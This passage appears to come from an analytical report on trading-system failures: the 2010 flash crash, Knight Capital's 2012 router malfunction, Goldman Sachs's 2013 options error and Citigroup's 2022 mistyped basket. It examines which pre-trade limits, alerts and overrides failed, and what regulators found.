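The researchers also compared 6 May 2010 with 9 August 2011, when the exchange handled more messages than on any previous day. The two afternoons were similar in market stress, message traffic and the general path of prices, apart from the sudden plunge and rebound in 2010, so stress and heavy message traffic were not enough to produce a crash. In the researchers' simulation, the probability of a crash depends on the ratio of high-frequency traders who take liquidity to investors who trade on their view of what shares are worth.

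The researchers are cautious about their conclusions. The paper is a draft, nobody can rerun the day, and they could not see the code of the other algorithms in the market. They accept that some program might have reacted to Sarao's distant orders in a way their statistics would miss. They also found that reports of SPY trades began to arrive late at almost the moment the crash started, so traders saw increasingly old prices. No earlier account had mentioned this. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label the trades as late, and the recovery followed at once. The labelling began shortly after CME's five-second pause, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the recovery. The late reports may have been just a symptom of heavy trading, or they may have given firms a sound reason to withdraw.

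Current evidence best supports the official account of the sequence of events, though the selling program was at most one necessary part of it. Spoofing is the weakest candidate for a main cause. The five-second trading pause is usually credited with stopping the fall, which is plausible but unproven.

### Who could have withdrawn the permission

The exchange could have refused Mizuho's J-Com order by comparing two numbers, but no such comparison would have caught the selling program's order. The program sent it as hundreds of small child orders at market prices, and CME Group reported that its credit controls, order size limits and price checks all worked as designed. The total was large, but the seller had the money and a legitimate purpose. Later that year the SEC adopted a market access rule that requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange, but the rule mainly guards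 against errors and excessive credit.

Waddell & Reed could have set a condition when it gave the instruction. A rule to stop selling if the E-Mini fell 2% below its 2:32 price would have halted the program before the exchange paused the market. A ceiling of 300 contracts a minute would have broken the feedback loop by keeping resales from speeding up the program. People also had more than 13 minutes between the first sale and the pause to cancel the order, longer than the whole J-Com episode, but nobody did.

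Either condition would have had a drawback. At 300 contracts a minute, the sale would have taken more than four hours, and the stock market was due to close in less than an hour and a half. A price limit suspends a hedge just when the portfolio is losing money. If the 5% fall had been permanent and the company had sold nothing beforehand, the missing hedge would have cost it about $200 million. A company in that position may well prefer to sell at any price, and no broker or exchange could have known whether this one still wanted to at 2:45.

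Only the client could decide that, and its instruction didn't address it. The program's permission to sell depended only on how many contracts remained, not on market conditions. As instructed, it kept selling through the collapse and the rebound until it had sold all 75,000 contracts.

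## Knight Capital, 2012: a router that no limit could stop

On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a broker and market maker in Jersey City, was meant to fill 212 small orders from private investors. It lacked a working count of its trades, unlike the program that sold futures on 6 May 2010, which counted correctly and stopped at 75,000 contracts. In about 45 minutes, Knight's program made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and the resulting positions cost the firm over $460 million.

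Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC order that settled the case against the firm. The order is the most detailed public account of that morning. Knight accepted it without admitting or denying the findings, so no court has tested them.

### A retired function and a reused flag

The program was a router named SMARS, which both split parent orders into child orders and sent these to the market.

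Until 2003 Knight used a function of SMARS called Power Peg. Power Peg counted the shares traded by its child orders and stopped sending them once the total reached the size of the parent order. When Knight stopped using Power Peg, it left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it.

In 2005 Knight moved the share count to an earlier point in the SMARS code so that another application could use it. This left Power Peg without a working count, so it would send child orders endlessly if anything switched it on. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move. The defect did no harm for seven years because nobody was using Power Peg.

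On 3 July 2012 the SEC approved the New York Stock Exchange's Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme to attract private investors' orders, and it opened on 1 August. Knight wrote new SMARS code so that its customers could take part. This code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg when set to "yes". In the new code, a "yes" activated the functions for the exchange's scheme instead. The reuse was safe only if the new code replaced Power Peg on every server, as Knight intended.

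SMARS ran on eight servers. From 27 July Knight installed the new code on a few at a time, and a technician failed to copy it to one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required it. When the market opened on 1 August, a "yes" therefore activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

Some later accounts describe the installation differently from the SEC order, which mentions no script. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) attributes the mistake to a script that failed without reporting an error when its connections dropped, and *Software is infrastructure* (2025) mentions both manual work and a silently failing script. The SEC's version is safer to rely on because it rests on an investigation of the firm. The difference matters little for prevention, because comparing the software on all eight servers would have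 exposed the mistake in either case.

### From 212 orders to 4 million trades

Suppose a customer wants to buy 500 shares. A working router sends a child order for 100, records the purchase, and repeats this until its count reaches 500. On the eighth server, Power Peg never received the count, so it kept sending child orders at high speed after the fifth purchase. The average trade that morning was for about 100 shares, but the average parent order led to almost 19,000 trades and 1.9 million shares.

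The router kept buying the stocks customers had wanted to buy and selling the ones they had wanted to sell. By the end Knight had a long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks, which it did not want, and a short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, which it had sold without owning and would have to buy back. Anyone who looked only at the difference between the two positions would have seen about $350 million instead of the total of $6.65 billion.

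The router also moved prices against Knight. In 75 of the stocks, its trades made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reported that shares of Wizzard Software, a small company, rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before. Knight's own buying had raised the prices it paid, and its own selling had lowered the prices it received. It lost about 7% of the value of the positions when it reversed these trades.

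Dividing the SEC's totals by 2,700 seconds shows roughly how fast the router traded, assuming a constant rate.

| Time after the fault began | Trades | Shares | Unwanted position | Eventual loss on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,480 | 147,000 | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 1 minute | 89,000 | 8.8 million | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | 444,000 | 44 million | $739 million | $51 million |
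| 45 minutes | 4 million | 397 million | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The real rate was probably lower at first and higher later. In a newspaper report that week, Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced compared trading on the New York Stock Exchange with the average of the previous seven days. Volume was 12% above average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third, and peaked at six times the average at 9:58. These figures cover all traders and stocks, so they show the pattern of Knight's activity only roughly.

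### Ninety-seven e-mails before the open

Knight's systems produced warnings of the fault an hour and a half before it caused any losses. Knight had also received orders for the new scheme from customers who wanted to trade before the official open. As SMARS processed these orders, an internal system began e-mailing a group of Knight's staff at about 8:01 a.m. The e-mails referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled", and the system had sent 97 of them by 9:30.

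Nobody acted on these messages. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived. Anyone who opened one and knew that Knight had meant to delete Power Peg would have had good reason to check the installation. The SEC concluded that a procedure for including such messages in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the whole event.

The e-mails already in staff inboxes named the router and the retired function. They would have been just as useful after 9:30, when staff were looking for the faulty program, but nobody used them for that either. IEEE Spectrum relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that staff searched through eight sets of software.

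### Limits that refused nothing

Most of Knight's pre-trade controls came too early on an order's path to catch the error. The customer interface, the order management system and the system for filling orders internally all checked orders before they reached SMARS, the last of Knight's systems on that path. The 212 parent orders passed these checks because there was nothing wrong with them. The error began inside SMARS, and Knight had no adequate check on the orders it sent out.

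One price control capped the limit price of child orders at 9.5% beyond the best price in the market when the parent order reached SMARS. But it did not apply to orders that Knight received before the open and meant to send to the opening auction, which included all 212 parent orders. Even if it had applied, the router could have traded any quantity of a stock whose price moved by less than 9.5%.

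The excess trades went into what Knight called the 33 Account, which temporarily held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any parent order. Another part of Knight's order handling had detected that the parent orders were complete, but nothing passed this information to SMARS. Knight's records therefore showed the trades as surplus while the router was still making more of them.

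Knight had set a $2 million limit on the gross position (long and short positions added together) in the 33 Account. At its average rate of about $2.5 million a second, the router would have passed this limit in 0.8 seconds. Even if it started at a tenth of that rate, it would have passed the limit in about eight seconds. The limit had no effect because Knight had not connected it to anything that could refuse an order.

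If Knight had connected it, and the loss had again been 7% of the position, the mistake would have cost about $140,000. That is the best case, because a limit based on completed trades depends on prompt reports of them. With reports ten seconds late, the router would have built up another $25 million before the limit took effect, still less than half of 1% of the final position. The position limits Knight did set for its trading groups did not count open orders, so they too would have reacted late.

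Knight relied instead on people watching a screen. Its main risk tool, PMON, showed positions after the trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so a user had to remember that the 33 Account's limit was $2 million. When trading was heavy, PMON fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. Senior staff nevertheless saw a large position building up in the account when the market opened. They could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account held positions from several sources.

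One of Knight's trading groups had software that automatically shut down certain strategies when their losses exceeded a limit. Knight had no such shutdown for SMARS, and no firm-wide capital limit that could block orders.

### Looking for the fault while the router kept trading

Knight's senior staff saw the position and the New York Stock Exchange noticed the strange trading early in the 45 minutes. The exchange's chief executive told investors that it contacted Knight "within minutes" of the open. According to a press report quoted by the website Slashdot and based on unnamed sources, the first call came at about 9:35, and the exchange had to call several times before it decided to shut the firm off. The SEC order does not confirm this and mentions only Knight stopping the orders, so it is uncertain who ended the trading.

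If Knight's position had grown at a constant rate, disconnecting SMARS at 9:35 would have avoided eight-ninths of it. The actual share was probably larger, because trading was still speeding up. Most of the delay came between detecting the problem and deciding to stop. Knight had no procedure for such an incident and left it mainly to its technology team, who tried to find and repair the fault while the router was still connected to the market. Disconnecting SMARS did not require a diagnosis, but the SEC found that the team lacked clear guidance on when to do it.

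One of the team's repairs made matters worse. The trouble had begun on the day the new software went live, so the team suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that had it. Those servers had been working correctly, but removing the code returned them to the old version of SMARS, which still contained Power Peg. Orders with the flag set to "yes" kept arriving and now activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

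The SEC does not give the time of this step. If orders were spread evenly over the servers, the step exposed up to eight times as many new orders to the fault. The peak in trading volume at 9:58 would be consistent with an even spread, but this is a guess based only on the timing.

Returning to the previous version of a program is a standard remedy after a failed update, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists automated rollback among the controls that Knight's case calls for. But automatically rolling back only the code would have spread the fault sooner. A safe rollback would also have restored the flag's old setting, so that customers' orders no longer arrived marked "yes". Turning off the flag, or refusing orders that carried it, would probably have kept new orders away from Power Peg without removing any code, but it might not have stopped the parent orders that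 Power Peg was already working on.

Other traders were astonished that the episode lasted so long. David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a minute or two would have surprised him. Howard Tai, a specialist in high-speed trading, said that every firm he had worked for had a kill switch as a last resort.

Fortune (2012) offered a partial excuse. Other fast traders can withdraw from the market as soon as they are uneasy, but a market maker has to stay open unless there is a major error. This may explain some hesitation in the first minutes, but it cannot explain 45 minutes of it, since a router that buys the same customer's shares thousands of times over is plainly a major error.

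After the event, regulators and exchanges discussed a kill switch that an exchange could use against a member firm. Thomas Joyce, Knight's chief executive, objected that it might stop all of a firm's trading when only one part had failed. IEEE Spectrum's *“Knuckleheads” in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims* called this an odd position for a man whose firm had no effective switch of its own. But Joyce had a point, because SMARS handled roughly 1% of US share trading and Knight as a whole about 10%, so cutting off the entire firm would have interrupted about ten times as much business as disconnecting the router. An exchange has less reason to cut off a whole firm if the firm can disconnect a single router on its own.

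### What a comparison with the parent order would have stopped

The SEC named the missing control plainly: a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with the orders that entered it. Before each child order leaves, such a check applies a simple test:

**shares already traded + shares in open child orders + shares in the new child order ≤ shares in the parent order**

For the customer who wants 500 shares, the first five child orders of 100 pass and the sixth does not.

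The SEC described the 212 orders only as small and did not publish their combined size. If they averaged 1,000 shares, the check would have let 212,000 shares through and refused the other 396.8 million, or 99.95% of what the router traded. Bloomberg's sources said the dormant program multiplied trades by a thousand. If so, the 212 orders averaged about 1,900 shares, and the check would have refused 99.9%. At the router's average trading rate, the refusals would have begun within about three seconds. Knight would have had no surplus position, because every trade that passed would have belonged to a customer.

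This comparison is better than a limit on the 33 Account, which allows $2 million of unwanted trading before it triggers and does not distinguish a faulty router from other sources of unmatched trades. The comparison blocks the first surplus order and identifies its parent order. It works only if the parent order is correct, so it would not have stopped the Mizuho employee's order for 610,000 J-Com shares or the 75,000 futures contracts in 2010.

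Power Peg once had a count that did the same job, but it was part of the program it was meant to stop, and Knight disabled it by accident while reorganising the code. A check just outside the router, with its own record of the parent orders, would have kept working after that change.

The SEC also listed three simpler precautions that could have averted the event or revealed the defect: a second check of the installation, attention to the e-mails, and a retest in 2005. Each addresses only one of the mistakes that led to this event. The comparison is the most valuable of the missing controls because it would have worked no matter why the router sent too many orders.

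### Which trades stood

The New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in six, according to The Trade, a magazine for professional investors. The six stocks were Wizzard Software, China Cord Blood, Reaves Utility Income Fund, E-House (China) Holdings, American Reprographics and Quicksilver Resources. The cancellations covered trades made between 9:30 and 10:15.

Even in these six stocks, the exchange cancelled only trades beyond a set price, which the market news service Mondo Visione listed for each stock. For Wizzard Software the threshold was $4.68, about a third above the previous night's close, so the exchange would cancel a sale to Knight at $14 but let one at $4.60 stand.

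All Knight's other trades stood, including those in at least 31 stocks whose prices had moved by more than 10% while its router was trading. Most of the position was wrong more in quantity than in price, so the rules on erroneous trades did not cover it. Knight asked the SEC to release it from more of the trades, but the SEC had become stricter about such requests after the 2010 flash crash. It refused, and Joyce complained on television that the trades had been errors by any definition (Associated Press, in Lincoln Daily News, 2012).

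It probably wanted to give everyone else certainty. Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chairman, said that clear rules about which trades could be cancelled had limited the event's impact, as had new circuit breakers that halted trading in some of the stocks (quoted in CMS's *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue*, 2012). Unlike in May 2010, traders could rely on a known rule, and Knight bore the cost. Schapiro later said that the SEC had no concrete plans to change the rules, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*.

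### Five days to find $400 million

Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2012, put the trading loss at $457.6 million and the total with legal and professional costs at $468.1 million. That was two and a half times its pre-tax profit for 2011. Knight also wrote $143 million off the value of businesses it had bought.

Knight arranged to sell the shares to Goldman Sachs at a discount to get rid of them quickly. The firm was short of cash, and customers had begun to send their orders elsewhere. Knight said the liquidity crisis would have threatened its ability to continue operating if it had not dealt with it at once.

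On 6 August a group of investors led by the investment bank Jefferies paid $400 million for preferred stock convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares at $1.50 each. Knight's shares had closed at $10.33 the day before the error, Financial Advisor reported. The investors received 73% of the company, according to WatersTechnology's *Knight is a Market Maker Once Again*, leaving existing shareholders with about a quarter of a firm that was worth much less.

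The New York Stock Exchange transferred Knight's market-making duties in 680 securities to a competitor, Getco, on the same day and returned them to Knight a week later. Getco, which was also one of Knight's rescuers, agreed to a merger that December. The two firms combined in July 2013, and Knight ceased to be an independent company.

### A rule already in force and an earlier warning

The law already required the controls that Knight lacked. The SEC's market access rule, which requires brokers to block erroneous orders and orders beyond a preset capital limit, had applied in full since the end of November 2011, eight months before the incident.

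Knight had reviewed its systems against the rule and concluded that it complied. Its compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned, or that PMON could not stop an order. Later reviewers were given an incomplete written description of the controls and spent much of their time correcting it.

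In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million through a mistake with test data. The firm had used the data over a weekend to rehearse disaster recovery, and on Monday morning one of its market-making desks was still using it to generate quotes. Knight responded by restricting that system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to a list. The second repair was a form of local refusal. All three were reasonable, but Knight applied them only to the system that had failed and did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders unchecked. Ten months later, one of those other systems, SMARS, lost the firm about 60 times as much.

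The case Knight settled in October 2013 was the SEC's first under the market access rule, according to the agency's press release (SEC, 2013). Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what the fault had already cost it. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed software, controlled its routers, linked capital limits to order entry and responded to incidents.

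The SEC found a second violation in the sales. US rules require a broker to borrow shares, or have good reason to think it can, before selling shares it does not own. SMARS sold such shares without meeting either condition and labelled many of the orders as sales of shares that Knight held. Checking that label against Knight's actual holdings would have blocked many of the sales in the 74 stocks, even with the router out of control.

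## Goldman Sachs, 2013, and Citigroup, 2022: limits that staff could override

Knight Capital had no check that could refuse the orders leaving its router. A year later, the investment bank Goldman Sachs had such a check on its options trading. It blocked many faulty orders, but an employee repeatedly lifted the block. In 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business clicked past a list of 711 warnings and set a program to sell shares worth $189 billion instead of the intended $58 million.

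A *soft block* is a warning that a trader can override, and a *hard block* is a limit that no individual trader can override. Citigroup had both. Goldman's block was harder to classify because someone outside the trading desk could switch it off.

### Goldman's one-dollar orders

An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell shares, usually 100 of them, at a fixed price until a set date. *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a summary of the case on the legal blog SEC Actions, describes the matching engine through which Goldman offered options to electronic trading customers. The engine held the bank's "axes", statements of what it would trade and on what conditions. When a customer's order arrived, the engine searched for a suitable axe and sent the matched pair to an exchange. If it found none, it sent the customer's order alone. An axe had to stay in the engine until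 a customer's order matched it.

On 19 August 2013 the bank switched to a new system without telling Mission Control, the unit that monitored options trading, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015). The regulator found that the employee who configured the system did not fully understand how orders would flow through it, and that nobody reviewed his work adequately (National Law Review, 2015). The next morning, the configuration error turned axes into live orders and priced each at $1. About 16,000 went to the options exchanges in less than an hour, according to the SEC (2015).

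Traders quote option prices per share. If an option is worth $4, a contract on 100 shares should sell for $400, but an order to sell at $1 may sell it for only $100. If the option is worth 50 cents, the same order does no harm, because nobody will pay $1. This may be why only some of the orders traded when the market opened, but about 1.5 million contracts, covering 150 million shares, still traded within minutes.

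The block that should have prevented this automatically shut off outgoing options orders when the bank's message rate passed a set level. It did not measure price, but a sudden burst of orders was a good enough sign of trouble. An employee in Mission Control lifted the blocks manually, without authorisation from the options traders, both before the market opened and during the first two minutes of trading. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that he believed he had the authority and that nobody objected.

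Goldman had a policy on lifting the blocks, but the SEC found that the bank had not circulated it properly and that the responsible staff did not fully understand it. The software evidently did not enforce the policy either, so the employee could lift the blocks whether or not the policy allowed it. Nobody in his unit knew of the previous day's change, so he had little reason to suspect a faulty installation. Before the open, he was still lifting blocks after the bank had stopped creating the orders and begun to cancel those already sent.

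Goldman's price limits were much wider before the market opened than during normal hours. The normal limits would have caught thousands of the $1 orders without anyone having to step in.

Goldman could have lost $500 million, or about $3.33 for each share the options covered. It lost only $38 million because the exchanges cancelled many of the trades or corrected their prices. The rules on clearly erroneous trades covered Goldman's mistake because it was in the price, whereas Knight's was mainly in quantity. Traders who had bought the cheap options in good faith bore the cost.

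The orders covered only shares and funds whose ticker symbols began with the letters I to K. Early press coverage, such as IR Impact's *Goldman Sachs trading glitch again spotlights electronic trading*, gave the range as H to L. In either case, the misconfigured router probably handled only part of the alphabet, and the same error across all symbols would probably have cost far more.

The SEC also faulted Goldman's firm-wide capital limit, although the limit played no part in the incident. The bank calculated its use of capital only every 30 minutes, left several business units out of the calculation for months, and had no automatic way to stop orders once it passed the limit. A half-hourly check could easily have missed 1.5 million contracts that traded within minutes. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty, less than a fifth of its loss, without admitting or denying the findings.

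### Fifty-eight million units

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, Citigroup Global Markets in London received a request to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares worldwide. The trade would leave the bank with a position of about $1.1 billion, exposed to changes in share prices. A trader set out to offset part of this risk by selling shares, starting with $58 million of European ones.

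Two UK regulators reconstructed what happened next, each in its own *Final Notice* (2024). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, an arm of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks.

The trader could normally have used a spreadsheet tool to work out which shares to sell, but it was unavailable that morning, so the trader entered the sale directly in the desk's order management system, PTE. The system accepted either a dollar value in the "Notional" field or a number of units of a European share index in the "Quantity" field. One unit cost $7,684.40, so a sale of $58 million needed about 7,550 units, but the trader typed 58 million in the quantity field. At that price the basket was worth about $446 billion, though both regulators give the figure as $444 billion. Its orders, in 349 shares across 13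 countries, averaged $1.3 billion instead of about $166,000.

The trader checked the total, but in the one field that was wrong. This field multiplied the number of units by the index's previous closing price, which came from an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader probably expected a minus sign on a sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

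If the feed had been working, the trader would have seen $444 billion before sending anything. A blank field would also have helped, because the trader would have had to look for the total elsewhere. Engineers say a system *fails closed* if it stops when an input is missing. PTE instead replaced the missing price with a number and continued.

### A list of 711 warnings

At 08:56, PTE opened a window headed "Trade Limit Warning". It listed 711 messages, 18 of them visible, and the trader would have had to scroll through another 39 screens to read the rest. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of the messages reported hard blocks and the others soft blocks, all in the same list. The window offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader overrode the soft warnings without scrolling down.

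PTE applied the following limits to orders bound for the bank's trading algorithms. The last column shows what Citigroup changed within eleven days.

| What PTE checked | Soft block | Hard block on 2 May | Hard block after 13 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each order | $50 million | $2 billion | $250 million |
| Number of shares in each order | None reported | 200 million | No change reported |
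| Each order as a share of average daily volume | 30% | None | 95% |
| Total value of the basket | $100 million | None | $4 billion |

The most useful message concerned the basket's total value, which the bank called "wave notional". It was at the bottom of the list and, because the price feed had failed, it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". Yet PTE displayed a total in the next window, so it could calculate one from the individual orders.

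Traders on this desk were used to clicking through the window. One of them closed it during an earlier mishap in November 2020 and explained that it often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. A trader learns little from a warning that also appears on correct orders, as the one on the J-Com employee's terminal had. Proper trades probably often triggered Citigroup's soft limits too, since a desk with $1.1 billion to hedge will sometimes want to sell more than $100 million at once.

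This is often called alert overload, and the FCA criticised the bank for it, arguing that a well-designed warning gives a trader time to pause and think. Overload does not fully explain what happened, because the trader then clicked "OK" on a second window, "Final Trade Confirmation", which showed only the number of remaining orders (291) and their total value (about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale).

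Neither regulator explains why staff overrode the limits. Someone who has just checked an order and found the expected figure may treat a confirmation as a formality. Any soft block, however clear, has this weakness because it relies on the person who made the mistake to find it. It also can't stop a dishonest trader, and the FCA said that one purpose of a hard limit on the basket was to protect against deliberate misuse.

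### From $444 billion to $1.4 billion

Most of the basket never reached a market. The figures below come from the FCA, and do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by PTE's hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Blocked on arrival at the next system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
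| Suspended while executing | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the cancellation | 283, in part | $1.4 billion |

PTE's hard blocks cancelled 58 orders, each worth more than $2 billion or covering more than 200 million shares, and let the other 291 through. So many breaches in one basket are strong evidence that the whole basket is wrong, but the software treated each breach separately. Even in a basket of the right size, cancelling some of the largest orders would have left a poor hedge, because the remaining shares would no longer have matched the index.

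The rest went to CitiSmart, the bank's system of trading algorithms, which blocked seven more orders because data was missing or markets were closed for the holiday. The trader had chosen a volume-weighted average price (VWAP) algorithm, which sells a little at a time, following the usual pattern of trading through the day. The algorithm relied on historical averages rather than current volume, so it did not speed up as the program that sold futures in May 2010 had.

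As a result, the bank sold less than 1% of the $189 billion in just under 14 minutes. Slicing the orders was the main reason. But if the algorithm had sold at an even pace until 16:30 in London, when the main European exchanges close, it would still have sold nearly $6 billion in those minutes. The suspensions probably account for much of the difference.

Four controls in CitiSmart suspended orders during the sale, mostly because the algorithm was sending too many messages. Another of the four suspended selling once a share's price had moved 15% from its level when the order arrived, for example from €100 to €85. It suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. Before March 2020 the threshold had been 5%, which would have suspended the same order at €95. Staff raised it when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years.

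Both regulators criticised this setting, and the FCA concluded that the old 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the sales. The size of that reduction is less clear, because the index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% below its previous close, and many shares may not have moved by 5% either. The old threshold would have helped most with the shares that fell furthest.

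CitiSmart also had no control that added the suspensions together. It suspended 85% of the orders in a single basket, and the remaining 42 orders kept trading.

The Algorithmic Service Desk, which monitored orders from the bank's own traders, could release suspended orders to the market. The desk covering for it that morning could resume those that the price control had stopped. Goldman's employee had used the same kind of power in 2013. The FCA mentions no release at Citigroup, so the automatic limits there held once triggered. But the covering desk did not know that the orders were a mistake. If someone there had blamed the suspensions on a falling market, they could have released some of the $163 billion.

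### Who was watching the screens

The Algorithmic Service Desk was short-staffed, with one post vacant for a year. At 08:48 on 2 May, because of planned leave, it handed its duties to the Electronic Execution desk, which normally looked after outside clients' orders and did not usually monitor suspensions in the systems of the bank's own traders.

Eight minutes later, CitiSmart put 284 alerts on the monitoring screen in six seconds, one for each order, because each was worth more than $25 million. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the screen showed that they all came from one trader on one desk. A call to that trader could have resolved the problem, but nobody passed the alerts on.

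The covering desk noticed that European shares were falling. Its staff answered clients' questions about the fall, called other trading desks in the bank and read the newswires for an explanation. They did not connect the fall with the alerts on their own screen, and learned the cause from a senior manager after the sale was over. The algorithm sold about $100 million a minute on average, so cancelling it two minutes after the alerts would have limited the sales to roughly $200 million.

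A second team, E-Trading Risk and Controls, monitored the bank's trading for signs of a disorderly market. Its system took a selection of alerts from CitiSmart and filtered out all but eight of those the basket had set off. In its notice, the FCA mostly calls the missing alerts information alerts, the kind that announced the 284 large orders, but in one passage it calls them suspension alerts. The Prudential Regulation Authority mostly says in its own notice that the system removed 226 of 234 suspension alerts, but once calls them information alerts.

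The second description is more likely to be right, because 226 and eight make 234, whereas removing all but eight of the 284 information alerts would have removed 276. The difference affects how soon the team could have known, because CitiSmart sent the information alerts within seconds of receiving the orders but could send suspension alerts only after selling had begun.

The team e-mailed the Electronic Execution desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the sale had ended. It received no answer and followed up four hours later.

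The trader discovered the mistake by accident. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. It showed a short position of $800 million, mostly in European shares and growing quickly, when it should have shown $1.075 billion of added exposure to share prices. The trader went back to PTE, saw the error, and cancelled the orders at 09:10:30 after several attempts.

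The trader therefore took about ten minutes to find the fault and about three and a half more to cancel the order. If the $800 million came entirely from the mistaken sale, the bank sold another $600 million during that time. Neither regulator says why the first attempts to cancel failed.

Without the trader's check, the algorithm could have continued with the 42 orders that no control had suspended. Citigroup lost $48 million on $1.4 billion of sales, or 3.4%. At the same rate, selling the remaining $24.6 billion would have cost about $840 million more. The loss might have been higher, since prices usually fall further as selling continues, or lower if controls had suspended more orders.

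### Limits that would have refused the basket

A hard limit on the basket's total value, set anywhere between $58 million and $444 billion, would have blocked the whole order before it reached CitiSmart. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had such a limit since May 2013, and in 2022 it was $4 billion. The bank had never added it to the European version of the same software.

A $4 billion limit is 69 times the intended sale, but it would still have blocked the order, because this kind of mistake multiplies an order by the price of the index. At $7,684.40 a unit, typing any number above about 520,000 in the wrong field produces a basket worth more than $4 billion. The limit would not have caught an extra zero, which would have turned $58 million into only $580 million. To block that mistake too, a desk would need a much lower limit, and would then have to split some of its genuine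 trades or seek approval for them.

The bank also had a hard limit that refused any order for more than 95% of the average number of the company's shares traded in a day, but it applied only to orders going straight to the exchanges or outside brokers. Orders bound for CitiSmart's algorithms had only the soft limit of 30%. This difference has some logic, because an algorithm spreads an order over time and so can handle a larger one safely. But the FCA found that the 95% limit would have cancelled every order in the basket. Even the smallest was therefore for more than 95% of an average day's trading in its share, too much for any algorithm to sell by the evening without disturbing the price. The hard limit tests an order against a fact about the company's shares rather than a sum of money someone has chosen, as does comparing an order for 610,000 J-Com shares with the company's 14,500.

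The $2 billion limit on each order was about 12,000 times the average order in the intended basket. Citigroup cut it to $250 million three days after the incident. The lower limit would have stopped many more of the orders but probably not all. Up to 291 orders of at most $250 million each could still have got through, for a total of up to $73 billion. That is more than a thousand times the intended sale, so a limit on single orders cannot replace a limit on their total.

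Even with the limits the bank already had, nothing would have reached CitiSmart if PTE had cancelled the entire basket whenever one of its orders broke a hard limit. Under that rule, though, one wrong price in the data could hold up a client's whole basket until staff had investigated and sent it again. A bank might therefore prefer to cancel a basket only after several breaches. This basket would still have been cancelled, because it had at least 58.

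Citigroup's tests were unlikely to find these gaps because the bank tested each system separately. An independent reviewer, whom the regulator had ordered the bank to appoint, pointed out that it had not tested how an order passed through several systems in turn. A test that sent an absurdly large basket from PTE towards a simulated exchange might well have shown that no system would reject it outright.

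### Four years of smaller failures

The Prudential Regulation Authority treated the basket as the worst of a series of failures going back to 2018. In several of them, staff changed, removed or bypassed a limit.

In May 2018 a client was moving its shares from another bank to Citigroup. To transfer one holding, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two orders cancelled each other out. The exchange rejected both because it did not accept single orders above €20 million. Staff on the Electronic Execution desk saw the rejected purchase, did not know that it was half of a pair, and split it into two smaller orders that the exchange would accept. The first, for 2 million shares with no price limit, reached the closing auction. The second was too late, and nobody noticed the rejected sale until the auction was over. The lone purchase drove up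 the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

The exchange had refused both halves, which would have left the bank with no position. The staff then resubmitted one half in smaller pieces, and the bank lost money. They had treated the limit as a formatting problem rather than a reason to ask what the order was for.

Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in equity derivatives changed the maximum value in another system, which gave clients automatic price quotes, about 985 times without the required approval, including 31 increases. They did not know they needed permission, much as the Goldman employee had believed he already had it. At both banks, the written rule reserved a power for someone else, but the software let any user exercise it.

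The bank's auditors reported in August 2020 that managers of its European share trading were not monitoring traders' overrides of soft blocks, including those in PTE, so nobody could tell how often traders overrode a warning or whether they had good reasons. The auditors also found that technology staff had still not made one limit change six months after the request.

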